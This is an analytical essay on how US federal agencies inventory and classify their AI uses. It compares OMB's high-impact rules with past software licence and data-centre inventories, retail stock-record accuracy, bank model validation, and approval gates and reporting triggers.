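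In 2024, before the second Trump administration, OMB already defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output was "a principal basis" for certain decisions. The main change in 2025 was to the list of presumed uses. Under the 2024 rules, the presumption applied whenever AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, and only the agency's chief AI officer could waive it. Under the 2025 rules, OMB presumes a listed use to be high-impact only if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so officials have to decide whether it does before the presumption applies. An "appropriate agency official" can then decide that the use isn't high-impact and notify the chief AI officer in writing, who may reopen the decision but doesn't have to approve it.

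Supporters of a narrower test worry that safeguards will overburden harmless tools. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) promised to hold AI to account through the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval. Stanford RegLab (2023) had raised a similar concern in a letter about the Biden administration's draft rules, which could have imposed extra procedures on almost any AI used in a benefits programme. The signatories pointed out that the Postal Service has relied on automatic digit recognition since 1965 and could not let each person who posts a letter opt out. They also argued that delay does harm, since officials already make many mistakes without AI. The letter supports treating a scanner differently from a tool that decides claims, but it predates the 2025 wording and doesn't endorse it.

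*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) defends the test much more fully. In this memorandum, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, tells agencies to ask what actually justifies a decision. Suppose AI summarises a job applicant's documents. The summary is not a principal basis for the decision if an official reads the documents, would reach the same result from them alone and records why. If the official just approves the AI's output, the summary is a principal basis and the agency must apply the safeguards. The memorandum covers only hiring and isn't an official OMB ruling, but it closes the most obvious loophole, which is to add a human signature and call the use low-impact.

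The answer depends on how officials behave, which a reader of the inventory can't see. An official who reads every application in full saves little time by using a summary, so there will be constant pressure to read less. AI can also shape a decision before anyone reviews the case. The Social Security Administration uses one model to pick out disability claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly, and others to flag likely errors for closer review. A person makes each final decision, but the models affect how much scrutiny a claim receives. Das and colleagues found that agencies had labelled almost half of such sorting tools high-impact, so officials seem divided over how to classify them.

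So far the test has left many uses in the high-impact category. Brookings counted 445 in 2025, up from 351 under the two older labels, although their share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Part of that fall came from the hundreds of research entries NASA added, and without NASA the 2025 share would be about 14%. Uses that lost the label could still be important. Nine of the 32 that Brookings identified were Justice Department law enforcement tools, and the downgraded uses included software that helps FBI field offices sort threats.

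Kupor's test seems reasonable for deciding which uses need burdensome safeguards, provided someone checks that the independent review happens, but it is a poor way to decide what to tell the public. OMB could use Friedler's broader question for disclosure and keep the narrower test for safeguards. The Postal Service would then have to describe its digit reader's role in one more field of the inventory, but would not have to offer anyone an appeal.

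### Identifiers, change logs and better blanks

Persistent identifiers would be the easiest fix and would simplify the others. Agencies already have to give OMB an identifier for each use, but the 2025 guidance allowed them to leave identifiers out of their public inventories. The guidance also bans reusing a retired identifier but doesn't explicitly require a continuing use to keep its own. Brookings found that the Education, Health and State departments were among those that published no identifiers in 2025, while Treasury offices followed different conventions. Health alone had 447 entries, which would be nearly two thirds of the 704 entries without identifiers.

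Some of the missing links may already exist inside agencies. The 2025 identifier for the Care Assessment Needs Score is VA-24-5501, and the "24" suggests that Veterans Affairs assigned it in 2024. If so, OMB could have saved researchers a lot of guesswork by publishing the identifier column that year.

Identifiers need rules for systems that merge or split. An agency that combines three chatbots into one could give the new entry its own identifier and list the three old ones as predecessors. A similar field could link a component to the system that contains it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*, the Hurricane Score ran inside another ICE program, the Risk Classification Assessment. Linking the two entries would help readers check whether ICE replaced the Hurricane Score with another score after retiring it. Identifiers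 and links would not reveal a system that an agency never listed, and an entry with a persistent identifier can still contain false answers.

Das and colleagues also recommend keeping a change log and leaving old answers visible. Each year, OMB could record which questions it had added, dropped or reworded for the whole government. Agencies would need to keep dated versions of their own files. OMB already publishes the combined inventory on GitHub, which preserves earlier versions of files, but it put the 2024 and 2025 editions in separate repositories with different columns. Even "the 2024 inventory" can mean more than one file, which is why the published growth rates for 2025 differ. Canada could soon face the same problem, because the second edition of its federal register, due by the end of 2026, will replace the first. Das and colleagues expect similar losses there unless the government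 adds identifiers and a record of changed fields.

A version history shows that an answer changed but not why. When a label changes, the researchers want agencies to give the old and new categories, the responsible office and the evidence, and to say whether the system, the criteria or the record changed. This would take little work, because only 57 linked uses are known to have moved between the highest category and the lower ones, 44 out of the highest and 13 into it. The greater risk is that agencies will write more stock sentences like the Justice Department's. Making them choose between "system", "criteria" and "record" would help, because each choice is a specific claim that an auditor can test. With Accurint, for instance, the department could hardly have chosen "system", because it described identical outputs in both years.

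The last repair is to stop using an empty cell to mean several different things. Veterans Affairs' 2025 entry for the GE Logiq E10, another ultrasound scanner, doesn't answer the question about personal data, although the department had to because the scanner was in use. The department didn't have to answer the question about an impact assessment, because it had labelled the scanner not high-impact. Das and colleagues would use one code for a required answer that is missing and another for an answer that isn't required, and add codes for answers that are pending, withheld by law or not applicable. OMB could generate many of these codes automatically from each entry's stage and label, but it would have to check those two fields first. In 2024 NASA gave the stage of its Mars rover's navigation software as "In production", which was not one of the five options, so the researchers couldn't determine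 which questions NASA had to answer.

Better codes would also protect agencies from unfair criticism. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that 63% of Homeland Security's 2024 entries did not indicate whether they used personal data, and that most of these were new or retired projects. In 2024, agencies had to answer that question only for uses in testing or operation, so Homeland Security was probably allowed to leave many of those answers blank.

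## What happened to inventories of computers, software and data centres

The AI inventory is too new to show whether agencies would maintain persistent identifiers and clearer codes. Lists of software and data centres have existed for longer, and auditors have examined the US government's lists several times since 2010. Researchers have also measured the accuracy of shops' stock records by comparing them with the goods on the shelf.

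### Software licences

A software licence is a right to use a program, often for a set number of people or machines. An agency that buys too many licences wastes money, and one that buys too few may owe the supplier extra fees. An accurate list can therefore save money, which an AI inventory rarely does.

Even so, GAO's *Federal Software Licenses* (2014) found comprehensive licence inventories at only two of 24 major agencies, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the National Science Foundation. Twenty had partial inventories and two had none. The Energy Department's inventory covered about 6% of its users. The Small Business Administration's left out several programme offices, as its AI inventory would years later. None of the 24 was fully tracking its licences and keeping its inventory up to date.

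An agency's inventory counted as "comprehensive" if it covered 80% of the agency's spending on licences, or its agency-wide agreements. This standard makes sense when the aim is to save money, because a few suppliers account for most of the cost. In fiscal year 2021, Microsoft received about $2.4 billion of the $5.16 billion that 23 agencies reported paying their most expensive suppliers, according to GAO's *Federal Software Licenses* (2024). The same standard would work poorly for AI. Homeland Security could leave out the Hurricane Score, which immigration officials built themselves, and probably still cover 80% of its AI spending. A coverage target for AI would have to give more weight to systems that affect people's rights or safety, however little they cost.

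In 2016 Congress passed the MEGABYTE Act, which required agencies' chief information officers to set up comprehensive software licence inventories. A House committee began grading agencies on them in June 2017, as part of a scorecard it published about twice a year. An agency got an A if it had a comprehensive, regularly updated inventory and used it to make cost-effective decisions, a C if it had such an inventory but didn't use it that way, and an F if it had no such inventory.

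The number of agencies graded C or better for software licences rose from three in June 2017 to seven that November, ten in May 2018 and 18 in December 2018, according to the December 2018 edition of the House Oversight Committee's *OGR Biannual IT Scorecard*. *Information Technology* (Harris, 2022), testimony to Congress by the GAO director who oversees these audits, reports that by December 2020 all 24 agencies had comprehensive inventories and used them to make decisions. The committee then dropped software licences from the scorecard.

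When GAO looked again three years later, for a 2024 report, it examined the five most widely used licences at each of nine agencies that spent a large share of their IT budgets on software. It asked whether the agencies tracked the licences in use and regularly compared them with purchase records. None of the nine did either fully. Five did both in part, and the Office of Personnel Management did some tracking but no comparison. Agriculture, HUD and Veterans Affairs gave GAO no adequate evidence of either.

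Comparing inventories with purchase records is a form of reconciliation, and it saved money where agencies did it. The State Department had planned to spend about $1 million on Java, a programming platform, but found in a review that its Oracle licences already included it. The Social Security Administration counted its own Microsoft server licences before signing a contract. Its officials said that relying on Microsoft's figures would have left the agency short of licences and cost it another $8.8 million.

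The Justice Department's procedure is especially relevant to AI because, like the AI inventory, it starts with a data call. Each year the department asks its component agencies how many Microsoft licences they have, then compares their answers with Microsoft's usage reports. The AI inventory's instructions don't require agencies to check their answers against a supplier's records. Even at Justice, GAO found no such comparison for the other four suppliers it examined. One of them was LexisNexis, which sells the department the Accurint search service listed in its AI inventory.

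### What the grades measured

The scorecard relied on GAO's follow-up of its 2014 recommendations, so an agency could pass by convincing GAO that it had carried them out. Agriculture did so in October 2017, when it showed GAO an inventory tool and sample reports from it. The department could also track how often people used each program on almost 6,500 computers. Energy gave GAO a baseline count of its licences, a plan for keeping the count current and, in August 2018, evidence that it had installed automated tools.

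To pass the scorecard, an agency had to update its inventory regularly as well as compile it. The Commerce Department had completed an initial inventory by February 2017 but still had an F in December 2018. GAO closed its recommendation about regular upkeep only in May 2020, after the department identified the tools its bureaus used and how often they ran them. HUD and the National Science Foundation both got an F in June 2017, although GAO had called their inventories comprehensive three years earlier. They may have failed for lack of regular updates, which GAO had not found at any agency in 2014.

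Evidence that an agency has a process for updating its inventory doesn't establish how many entries are correct. Someone has to compare a sample of entries with the software and contracts they describe. In its published reasons for accepting the work at Agriculture and Energy, GAO mentions no such sample and gives no error rate. The Department of Health and Human Services had its central IT office check data with its divisions, but GAO didn't report how many errors the checks found.

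NASA's experience suggests that an agency could get an A despite serious gaps in how it tracked licences. NASA had an A from November 2017. According to GAO, NASA's inspector general found in January 2023 that the agency had no centralised tool to discover, list and track licences, though federal policy required one. The inspector general also found that NASA had spent about $15 million on unused licences over the previous five years, a period that fell mostly after its first A.

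Carol Harris, the GAO director, described the 2024 results as "a real backslide" in an interview for Federal News Network's *Countdown to shutdown*. She may be right, but the results don't prove it, because the two rounds of grading measured different things. An agency could have a list covering 80% of its spending, use it to negotiate a cheaper contract and still not know how many people used each program. Harris also said that none of the nine agencies had "such an inventory", although her report found partial tracking at six of them.

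The inventories may have done poorly in 2024 because they had gone out of date, or because they had never been very accurate. Agriculture's record is consistent with either explanation. The department had shown GAO a working tool in 2017, but in the later review it supplied only screenshots and spreadsheets with licence counts, which GAO didn't accept as evidence of tracking. GAO doesn't explain what had happened to the tool. Officials argued that the department did not buy too many licences because its offices worked out exactly how many they needed. In December 2024 the department wrote a new tracking procedure, which it planned to revise or replace once it had a software management tool, due by March 2026.

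All 18 recommendations from the 2024 report were still open in January or February 2026, although GAO considered six of them partly addressed. Several agencies had written procedures but had not shown that they followed them for all their main licences. That April, the General Services Administration, which buys software and other goods for the government, acknowledged in its *Draft Guidance on Software Licensing Management* (2026) that agencies still struggled to keep accurate inventories. The draft also cites the perfect result of 2020 in a footnote.

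Congress has considered measuring accuracy more directly. The House passed the SAMOSA Act in December 2025 (Rep. Shontel Brown's office, *Rep. Brown Legislation to Save Taxpayer Dollars Passes House*, 2025). It would require agencies to assess their software licensing comprehensively. An earlier version, before Congress in 2022, would have required agencies to analyse the accuracy and completeness of their inventories before and after the assessment. A similar rule for AI would produce the accuracy figure that the present AI inventory lacks, provided agencies checked entries against systems and contracts instead of asking offices to confirm their own answers.

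The software inventories were useful despite their errors. Agencies told GAO that better licence management had saved about $2.1 billion since 2014, including about $65 million that Veterans Affairs attributed to analysing one of its licences. An agency can negotiate a better price for a widely used product even if its list omits hundreds of small ones. Likewise, an AI inventory with gaps can help an overseer scrutinise the systems it lists, but it doesn't help someone whose case is affected by an unlisted system.

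### Data centres that multiplied on paper

In 2010 federal agencies set out to close and combine data centres, the rooms and buildings that house their servers. The government had estimated that it had 1,100, but by July agencies had identified 2,094, according to Federal News Network's *How did the government miscount 1000 data centers* (2010). Doug Duenkel, an executive at the IT company Knight Point Systems, suggested that automated systems might have skipped servers that cost less than $2,500 or had no network address. The definition of a data centre had also changed during the count.

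The totals kept rising after that, but they don't form a single series, because some include centres that agencies had already closed.

| Date | Count | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 1,100 | The government's original estimate |
| July 2010 | 2,094 | Centres that agencies had identified |
| November 2015 | 10,584 | All centres identified, including 3,125 that had closed |
| August 2018 | 5,916 | The peak of an inventory that the government revamped in 2016 |
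| Before June 2019 | 12,062 | All centres identified, including 6,250 that had closed |

Eddy's *Government Making Progress With Data Center Consolidation* (2016) gives the 2015 count of data centres. Excluding closed centres, that count is 7,459, still more than three times the 2010 count. DatacenterDynamics' *GAO* reported the last total, which is 5,812 without the closed centres, close to the peak of 5,916 given in Nextgov's *GAO* (2020).

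Few people believed that agencies had built thousands of data centres while trying to close them. Ari Astles, an OMB spokeswoman, told ExecutiveGov that the count rose because reporting had improved and OMB had widened the definition to include centres of all types and sizes, not because there were many more centres. OMB ran the programme, so it had an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible because the wider definition could include a few servers in a small room. DatacenterDynamics pointed out that it is unclear how many centres agencies really added.

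In June 2019 OMB narrowed its definition of a data centre to purpose-built, physically separate spaces that met certain criteria, and it told agencies to stop reporting the rest. GAO found that agencies have left about 4,500 facilities out of their inventories since May 2019 because of the change. That is almost 20 times the 230 centres they expected to close over fiscal years 2019 and 2020.

There was a reasonable case for concentrating on large centres, where more money could be saved, but excluding smaller rooms made the inventory less useful for security. Those rooms still contained servers, and GAO warned that each facility was a potential way into government networks. OMB itself had previously identified some of them as possible security risks.

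OMB made a similar trade-off when it moved 20 common commercial uses of AI to a separate form. That form still records that an agency has a given kind of AI, whereas the excluded server rooms disappeared from the data-centre inventory.

The early data-centre counts also suggest that some of the AI inventory's growth may come from finding old systems, because a careful search can uncover as many old items as were already on the list. Suppose an agency lists 100 AI systems but has 160. The next year it starts 20, retires ten and finds the 60 it had missed. Its list grows from 100 to 170, or 70%, while its actual use of AI grows from 160 to 170, or 6%. Agencies can distinguish new systems from newly found ones because the 2025 form asks when a deployed use began. A system that first appears with a start date of 2021 should count as a late discovery, not as new AI.

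An agency that finds 60 old systems has improved its inventory, so overseers shouldn't treat the higher count as a failure. They may need to say this openly, because officials who expect criticism for every late entry have a reason to stop looking. A sudden fall in the count deserves at least as much scrutiny as a rise, since a new definition can remove systems from the inventory while they are still running.

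Counts can also mislead when the total is missing. In a 2020 review, GAO found that OMB's measures of progress counted the servers that agencies had virtualised, meaning set up to do the work of several machines, but not the total number of servers. If the number of virtualised servers rose from 100 to 150 while the total rose from 200 to 400, the virtualised share would fall from 50% to 37.5%. AI oversight has a similar problem when inventories omit systems. An agency that has assessed 50 of its 80 listed high-impact systems can report a rate of 62.5%, but if it has 20 more that it never listed or assessed, the true rate is 50%.

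The House scorecard graded data centres too. In December 2018 only four agencies had an A, and two of those had no data centres of their own. During 2020 and 2021 all 24 agencies got an A, and the committee dropped this item as well, according to Harris's later testimony. The grades measured savings, closures and efficiency, so they don't show whether the inventories were accurate. Agencies made progress, but the narrower definition may have made the goals easier to meet.

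### Configuration databases and architecture records

Many organisations keep a configuration management database, which lists their IT components and the links between them. An entry for a payroll program might list the server it runs on, the database it reads and the office that depends on it. Before engineers switch off a server, they can check these links to see what else will stop working.

A record of the links between components is harder to keep accurate than a simple list, because a change to one component can make several entries wrong. If a program has ten links and each independently has a 95% chance of being recorded correctly, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. An AI system can depend on a model, several data sources and the larger system it runs in, so an inventory that recorded these links would need more upkeep than one that listed only names and purposes.

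Good measurements of these databases are hard to find. Consultancies and suppliers often repeat high failure rates, but those rates don't measure accuracy alone. They can also count projects that ran late or databases that nobody used. Without a published definition and sample, a failure rate can't be compared with GAO's findings or with stock counts.

Enterprise architecture is the practice of mapping how an organisation's business processes, applications and computers fit together. It produces a related kind of record, and researchers studying it have been more open about their methods. For *Enterprise Architecture Documentation*, Roth, Hauder and colleagues surveyed 140 practitioners about how they documented their organisations' systems and kept the records up to date. They concluded that organisations struggled with the work and lacked concrete guidance on it.

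The survey suggests that upkeep is a common difficulty, including in organisations that employ specialists for it. It can't provide an error rate, because it collected practitioners' accounts of their experience and did not compare their records with the systems. Practitioners are also likely to notice the errors that cause them trouble and overlook entries that nobody uses, which in an AI inventory may be the entries that most need checking.

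### Stock records and the shelf

DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. Stock records would seem to be among the easiest inventories to keep accurate, because a shop's computer can add each delivery and subtract each sale without a data call.

Frequent updates can't correct errors caused by events that nobody records. If someone steals a shirt, or a cashier scans one item twice instead of scanning two different ones, the computer's stock figure becomes wrong. Later deliveries and sales change the figure, but the error remains until someone counts the shelf. An automatic feed into an AI inventory could likewise record every new contract promptly and still miss an office that had stopped using the product or started using it for something else.

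DeHoratius and Raman found that differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in record inaccuracy, and differences between stores for only 2.7%. The remaining 71% or so lay within categories and stores. Records were also more accurate where the retailer had better auditing practices. This was an association across stores and products, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment, but the explanation is straightforward because a physical count reveals the correct number.

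An auditor of that retailer would gain more by sampling many kinds of product than by visiting many stores. The same approach might not work for government AI, because the 37 stores belonged to one company and presumably followed similar procedures, while federal agencies run their inventories quite differently from one another. An auditor of the AI inventory should therefore sample across agencies as well as across types of AI, such as chatbots, risk scores and face recognition.

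A more recent study of about 100 stores found a similar error rate, with around 60% of a million product records wrong, according to RGIS, a company that sells stock counts. Some stores counted their stock and corrected their records while others carried on as usual, and the corrections raised sales by 4–8%. Comparing the two groups gives better evidence that corrections raise sales than a before-and-after figure would. However, RGIS has a commercial interest in the result, so the earlier academic study is the safer source for how common errors are.

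A shop's stock record counts as wrong even if it lists 11 items when there are ten, so a shop can have an error rate of 60% or 65% without missing most of its stock. In the study that RGIS describes, the average error was about six items in either direction. For the AI inventory, too, the share of wrong entries would be of little use without a measure of how serious the errors were. A misspelled product name and a false "not high-impact" label would each make one entry inaccurate, but only the false label would excuse an agency from the safeguards for high-impact systems.

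The federal AI inventory has no figure comparable to the 65%, but checking a random sample of 100 entries against the systems they describe would estimate the overall error rate to within about 10 percentage points. This would take far less work than counting the stock in 37 shops, although each check would take much longer.

### How AI differs from ordinary IT

The clearest example of a problem that AI shares with other software is one product being listed under several names. Agencies reported "Office 365 G3", "Office 365 Suite" and other names to GAO for what may all have been Office 365 Government. GSA's draft recommends recording standard names and the manufacturer's part number, which would identify the product whatever an agency called it.

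A part number alone would not be enough for AI, because the inventory lists uses rather than products. All 102 entries that ran on Microsoft Copilot in 2025 could have the same part number, though some might involve drafting emails and others more serious work. Each AI entry therefore needs one code for the product and another for the use. An overseer could then find every listed use of a faulty product, and could still follow a use after the agency changed suppliers.

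Software bundles also make AI harder to trace. Commerce gave GAO a list of about 140 Microsoft products but could not identify which was the most widely installed. Six agencies could not give prices for individual products because their suppliers sold them together. If an agency can't find the price of a whole program in its records, it is unlikely to find an AI feature that the supplier added later. Comparing an AI inventory with purchase records should find systems bought under their own contracts, such as a fraud detector, much more reliably than AI inside office software.

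Missing owners are another shared problem. In its draft, GSA asks agencies to record a business owner, a technical owner, a contracting officer and someone who administers the software inventory. The published AI inventory includes one contact email. Naming people in several roles would help when one of them leaves. For AI, it would also help an overseer find the right person, since an engineer may know which model a system runs on but not how much weight a caseworker gives its output.

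Unrecorded retirements are easier to catch when the agency has to pay for the product, because an unused licence still produces a bill and a subscription has an end date. GSA recommends reviewing how much people use a program at least three months before its licence expires. An agency could use the same date to check whether a bought system in its AI inventory is still in use and still does the same job. Systems that an agency built itself, such as the Hurricane Score, have no licence to renew, so it would have to set its own review date for them.

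Other questions in an AI inventory have no counterpart in a hardware list. A list of laptops can be accurate without saying what they are used for, but an AI system's purpose matters because the same face-matching program can unlock an official's phone or identify a person in an immigration stop. Software lists are moving in this direction. GSA now suggests including a short description of each use, but the description is meant to help manage licences and doesn't cover who might be harmed or whether they can appeal.

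AI can also change in ways that a count of licences or machines does not show. After a silent model update, an agency has the same number of licences, users and product name as before, so its software inventory is still correct. But its answers about testing in the AI inventory may now describe a model it no longer uses.

The hardest difference is that some fields in an AI inventory record judgments, which can't be checked the way a count of shirts can be checked against the shelf. Two officials can examine the same prisoner-scoring tool and disagree about whether it is high-impact, as two Justice Department offices did with PATTERN. An auditor can check whether each official gave a reason that fits the evidence. The agency could also have two reviewers label each use independently and publish how often they disagreed. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the definition was unclear, while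 agreement would mean the labels were consistent, though not necessarily right.

This kind of review would be impractical for software licences. GAO reported that the Department of Health and Human Services alone had more than 4 million of them, from over 12,000 publishers, in its first full inventory. The government-wide AI inventory is much smaller, and only about 227 of its entries in 2025 were both deployed and high-impact. If two people each spent a day on every one of those entries, the review would take 454 days of work, or about two years of one employee's time. Checking every use that agencies had labelled as not high-impact would take longer, but a random sample would be enough to estimate how many were mislabelled.

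## Approval gates and reporting triggers

An office must renew a software licence to keep using the program, so somebody looks at it at least once per contract. But an AI inventory mostly depends on officials answering a data call, and an office loses little by answering badly. An approval gate gives officials their own reason to record a system, because they can't switch it on or pay for it until it has an inventory entry. A reporting trigger, which requires the owner to update the entry within a set time after a particular event, is weaker because the system keeps running if the owner forgets.

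### Security authorisation

A federal information system needs an authorisation to operate, which is a formal decision that its security risks are acceptable. At the Office of Personnel Management, an AI system must undergo a security impact assessment and obtain this authorisation before deployment, according to the agency's *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). A governance board chaired by the agency's director reviews the system's likely impact and approves its progress through the stages of development. The chief information officer's staff update the inventory during this process. If the system later breaks the rules, the board can suspend the authorisation. Staff then revoke access, archive the data and change the inventory entry.

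That last step links the inventory entry to a system's retirement as well as its introduction, but only when the board shuts the system down. If a team stops using a tool on its own, the entry can still stay in the inventory as though the tool were in use.

OPM also doesn't make an inventory entry a condition of the authorisation it requires, so a team could in principle get a system authorised without listing it in the agency's inventory. For the authorisation to work as a gate, the official who signs it would have to reject any AI system without an entry.

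Even then the gate would have a large gap, because an authorisation covers a whole information system, which may be a platform with dozens of functions. OMB says its AI rules apply to the functions that use AI "rather than to the entirety of an information system". Suppose an agency authorises a case-management platform in 2022, when it contains no AI. In 2025 the supplier adds a feature that summarises files, and a year later it adds one that ranks cases by urgency, which could well be high-impact. The platform is already authorised, so unless the agency treats the new features as a reason to review it again, staff can start using both without applying for anything, and the gate will miss them.

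The Agriculture Department's authorisation records appear not to show which systems contain AI, since the department planned to spend part of fiscal year 2026 finding out (USDA, 2025). In fiscal year 2025 it developed a process for reviewing generative AI in commercial software, but it found it hard to learn which underlying models its suppliers used. Suppliers were also adding generative AI quickly, which made the reviews harder.

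The General Services Administration's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025) requires a new authorisation when AI is added to an existing IT tool. Someone still has to notice the addition, so the component triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose for silent updates would be useful here too.

Agencies could also use authorisation records to find AI uses that the gate missed. OMB asks whether each use has an authorisation and, if so, which system it belongs to. An agency could take its full list of authorised systems, cross off those that appear in an inventory entry, and ask the owners of the remaining systems whether they contain AI. This would work badly at present because, as Das and colleagues found, agencies answer OMB's question for fewer than half of the entries that require it. It would also miss unlisted uses on any platform that already has one listed use.

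An approval gate would mainly get new systems into the inventory sooner. If an agency starts 40 systems a year, runs a yearly data call and takes 37 days to publish the results, about 24 systems will be missing from its inventory on an average day. If a gate caught 60% of new systems and the agency published those entries immediately, about ten would be missing. Existing entries would still go out of date as fast as before.

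### Purchase and budget approval

A purchase gate applies before the agency has anything to authorise. At GSA, an office that wants new software submits a request. Larger IT purchases also go through reviews under the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act, a 2014 law that strengthened chief information officers' control over IT spending. GSA's chief AI officer works with the staff who run these processes to identify AI in the requests. A committee then reviews each AI request, including those made before a purchase, and decides on it before deployment. GSA requires every AI use, even a pilot, to be listed in its central inventory with its funding source.

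The Labor Department keeps a list of authorised AI tools. An office that wants an unlisted tool has to wait for the chief AI officer's staff to review the tool's security and add it to the list (Department of Labor, 2025). The department also assesses each use separately, and it won't authorise a use if the office and the AI staff can't agree on the assessment.

The second check, the review of uses, matters because a tool needs approval only once. An office that starts using an approved chatbot to sort workers' complaints isn't asking for a new tool, so only this review could catch the change. The review depends on the office reporting the new use, which is harder to block than an unapproved program.

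A purchase gate should keep AI systems from being left out of the inventory, as the Small Business Administration's fraud pilot was. If the agency's contract with Palantir was for that pilot, a contracting officer could have asked for an inventory entry before signing.

Purchase gates miss systems that an agency builds itself, such as the Hurricane Score, as well as free tools, borrowed systems and AI features added to software it already owns.

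Budget approval could catch some systems built in-house, because programmers and computers cost money even without a contract. GSA's governance board reviews proposed AI investments together with the agency's other risks, so an office that wants funding has a reason to describe its plans. But AI often isn't visible in a budget. In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) examined fiscal year 2025 budget requests across 266 agencies and found 94 that mentioned AI activities. Of these, 60 gave AI its own line, while the other 34 included it in broader technology spending or gave no amount.

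A budget official who looked only for AI lines would therefore have missed more than a third of the agencies that openly mentioned AI. A small model that two analysts build during their working hours would be even harder to find. Budget approval seems worth using for large projects, but it is a poor way to find the small tools an inventory is most likely to miss.

### Independent validation in banks

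Banks have more experience with this kind of gate. A bank's "model" is a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. After developers build and test a model, people with enough independence and expertise to challenge them check its assumptions and data and compare its outputs with what happened. This validation generally comes before the model's first use, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The bank's model inventory holds information about models in use and under development, so managers can see their individual and combined risks.

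Banks are supposed to keep monitoring a model after validation, and to consider further analysis before they use it for a new purpose. In theory, this handles change better than a one-time security approval. A federal agency that followed the same practice would have to look again at a tool approved for summarising reports when an office used it to summarise benefits interviews.

A tool can go into use without passing the gate. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validation is complete, though it should then explain the limitations to those concerned and consider restricting the model or monitoring it more closely. A developer who wants to avoid validation can also argue that their tool isn't a model, since the definition sensibly excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind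 it.

The American version of this gate now has little legal force. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and a third bank regulator replaced their 2011 guidance. The new guidance calls a comprehensive inventory "common industry practice" and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, and leaves banks to decide what controls those systems need. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

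A bank can therefore have a complete inventory under the guidance without listing any chatbots. There are reasons not to set fixed rules for technology that is changing so quickly, but chatbots could be excluded from validation and still be listed in the inventory. A bank could record a chatbot's owner and purpose long before anyone agreed on how to validate it.

British supervisors have moved the other way. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in *SS1/23* (2023) for banks with permission to calculate capital requirements using their own models. The principles took effect in May 2024. On April 16, 2026, the day before the American change, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) extended them to those banks' stress-test models. They remain supervisory expectations, and the PRA (2026) states that they are not conditions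 for permission to use internal models.

The available evidence suggests that model inventories in British banks have errors too. Oliver Wyman (2025), a consultancy, brought together heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies in October 2025. It reported that early experiments with AI had exposed structural gaps in how firms managed their inventories. Its summary doesn't give an error rate or the number of missing models, and Oliver Wyman has a commercial interest in the finding because it advises banks on such problems.

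According to Jaywing, another consultancy, the PRA pointed out cases where a bank had listed AI models in its inventory but classed them as low complexity, although its own policy required at least medium. Jaywing doesn't say how many banks or models were involved.

The PRA's example points to a weakness that gates in government are likely to share. An owner who needs an entry to get approval has a good reason to create one, but if a higher classification means more work, the owner also has a reason to choose a lower one. A gate can therefore reduce missing entries while adding wrong labels. The error in the PRA's example would be easy to prevent, because software could reject any AI model marked "low" under a policy that sets the minimum at "medium". Software can't as easily check whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision, so someone other than the owner should decide the label.

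### Events that start a clock

The clearest reporting trigger in the US rules is a waiver decision. A chief AI officer who grants or withdraws a waiver must report it to OMB within 30 days. The decision is easy to date because a waiver requires a written determination, so an auditor can compare the date on that document with the date OMB received the report.

The same agency official grants waivers and reports them to OMB, so OMB might not notice a missing report. The inventory offers one way to check. Now that the April 2026 deadline for safeguards has passed, any deployed, high-impact use listed without an impact assessment should have a waiver. If OMB has no record of one, the agency has failed either to report a waiver or to apply the safeguard.

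Waiver reports are also due sooner than updates to the inventory they depend on. If an agency deploys a system in February and waives a safeguard for it in March, the agency should report the waiver to OMB by April, but the system's inventory entry may not be due until the next yearly submission.

Labor has a broader trigger. Its offices must report changes to existing uses "as soon as they are known". This covers almost any change, including a new model or a new purpose, but the duty to report begins only when somebody learns of the change. If a supplier replaces a model without telling the department, no one has broken the rule. Even when an official knows, an auditor would struggle to prove when they found out.

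The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) is writing a procedure with narrower triggers. Staff would update an entry, for example, when the agency approves a model for production or changes its risk designation (NARA, 2025). These are internal decisions, so each should leave a dated record that an auditor can compare with the inventory. However, these triggers would miss an unannounced model update. An agency could sensibly combine them with broader ones, setting fixed deadlines for reporting its own decisions and a general duty to report everything else.

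GSA requires AI systems in production to be re-registered every year, which partly solves the problem of unrecorded retirements. If systems that weren't re-registered lost their approval, the agency would find abandoned tools without asking who had stopped using them. GSA's plan describes yearly registration as a requirement, but it works as a gate only if missing it has a consequence such as losing approval.

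### What agencies say they do

Under OMB's 2024 memorandum, agencies had to publish plans for complying with its AI rules. Wang and colleagues read the 42 plans available by October 20, 2024, and scored them on 18 criteria. They didn't have OMB's template for the plans, so they reconstructed it from passages that several agencies had quoted.

Of 42 agencies, 31 (74%) described how they would collect AI uses from all their offices, but 19 (45%) did not explain how their inventories would be comprehensive. Half explained how they would keep track of changes to existing uses, and 15 had a procedure for collecting uses that might qualify for exclusion. An agency can't check whether its offices are applying the exemptions properly if it never sees the exempt uses.

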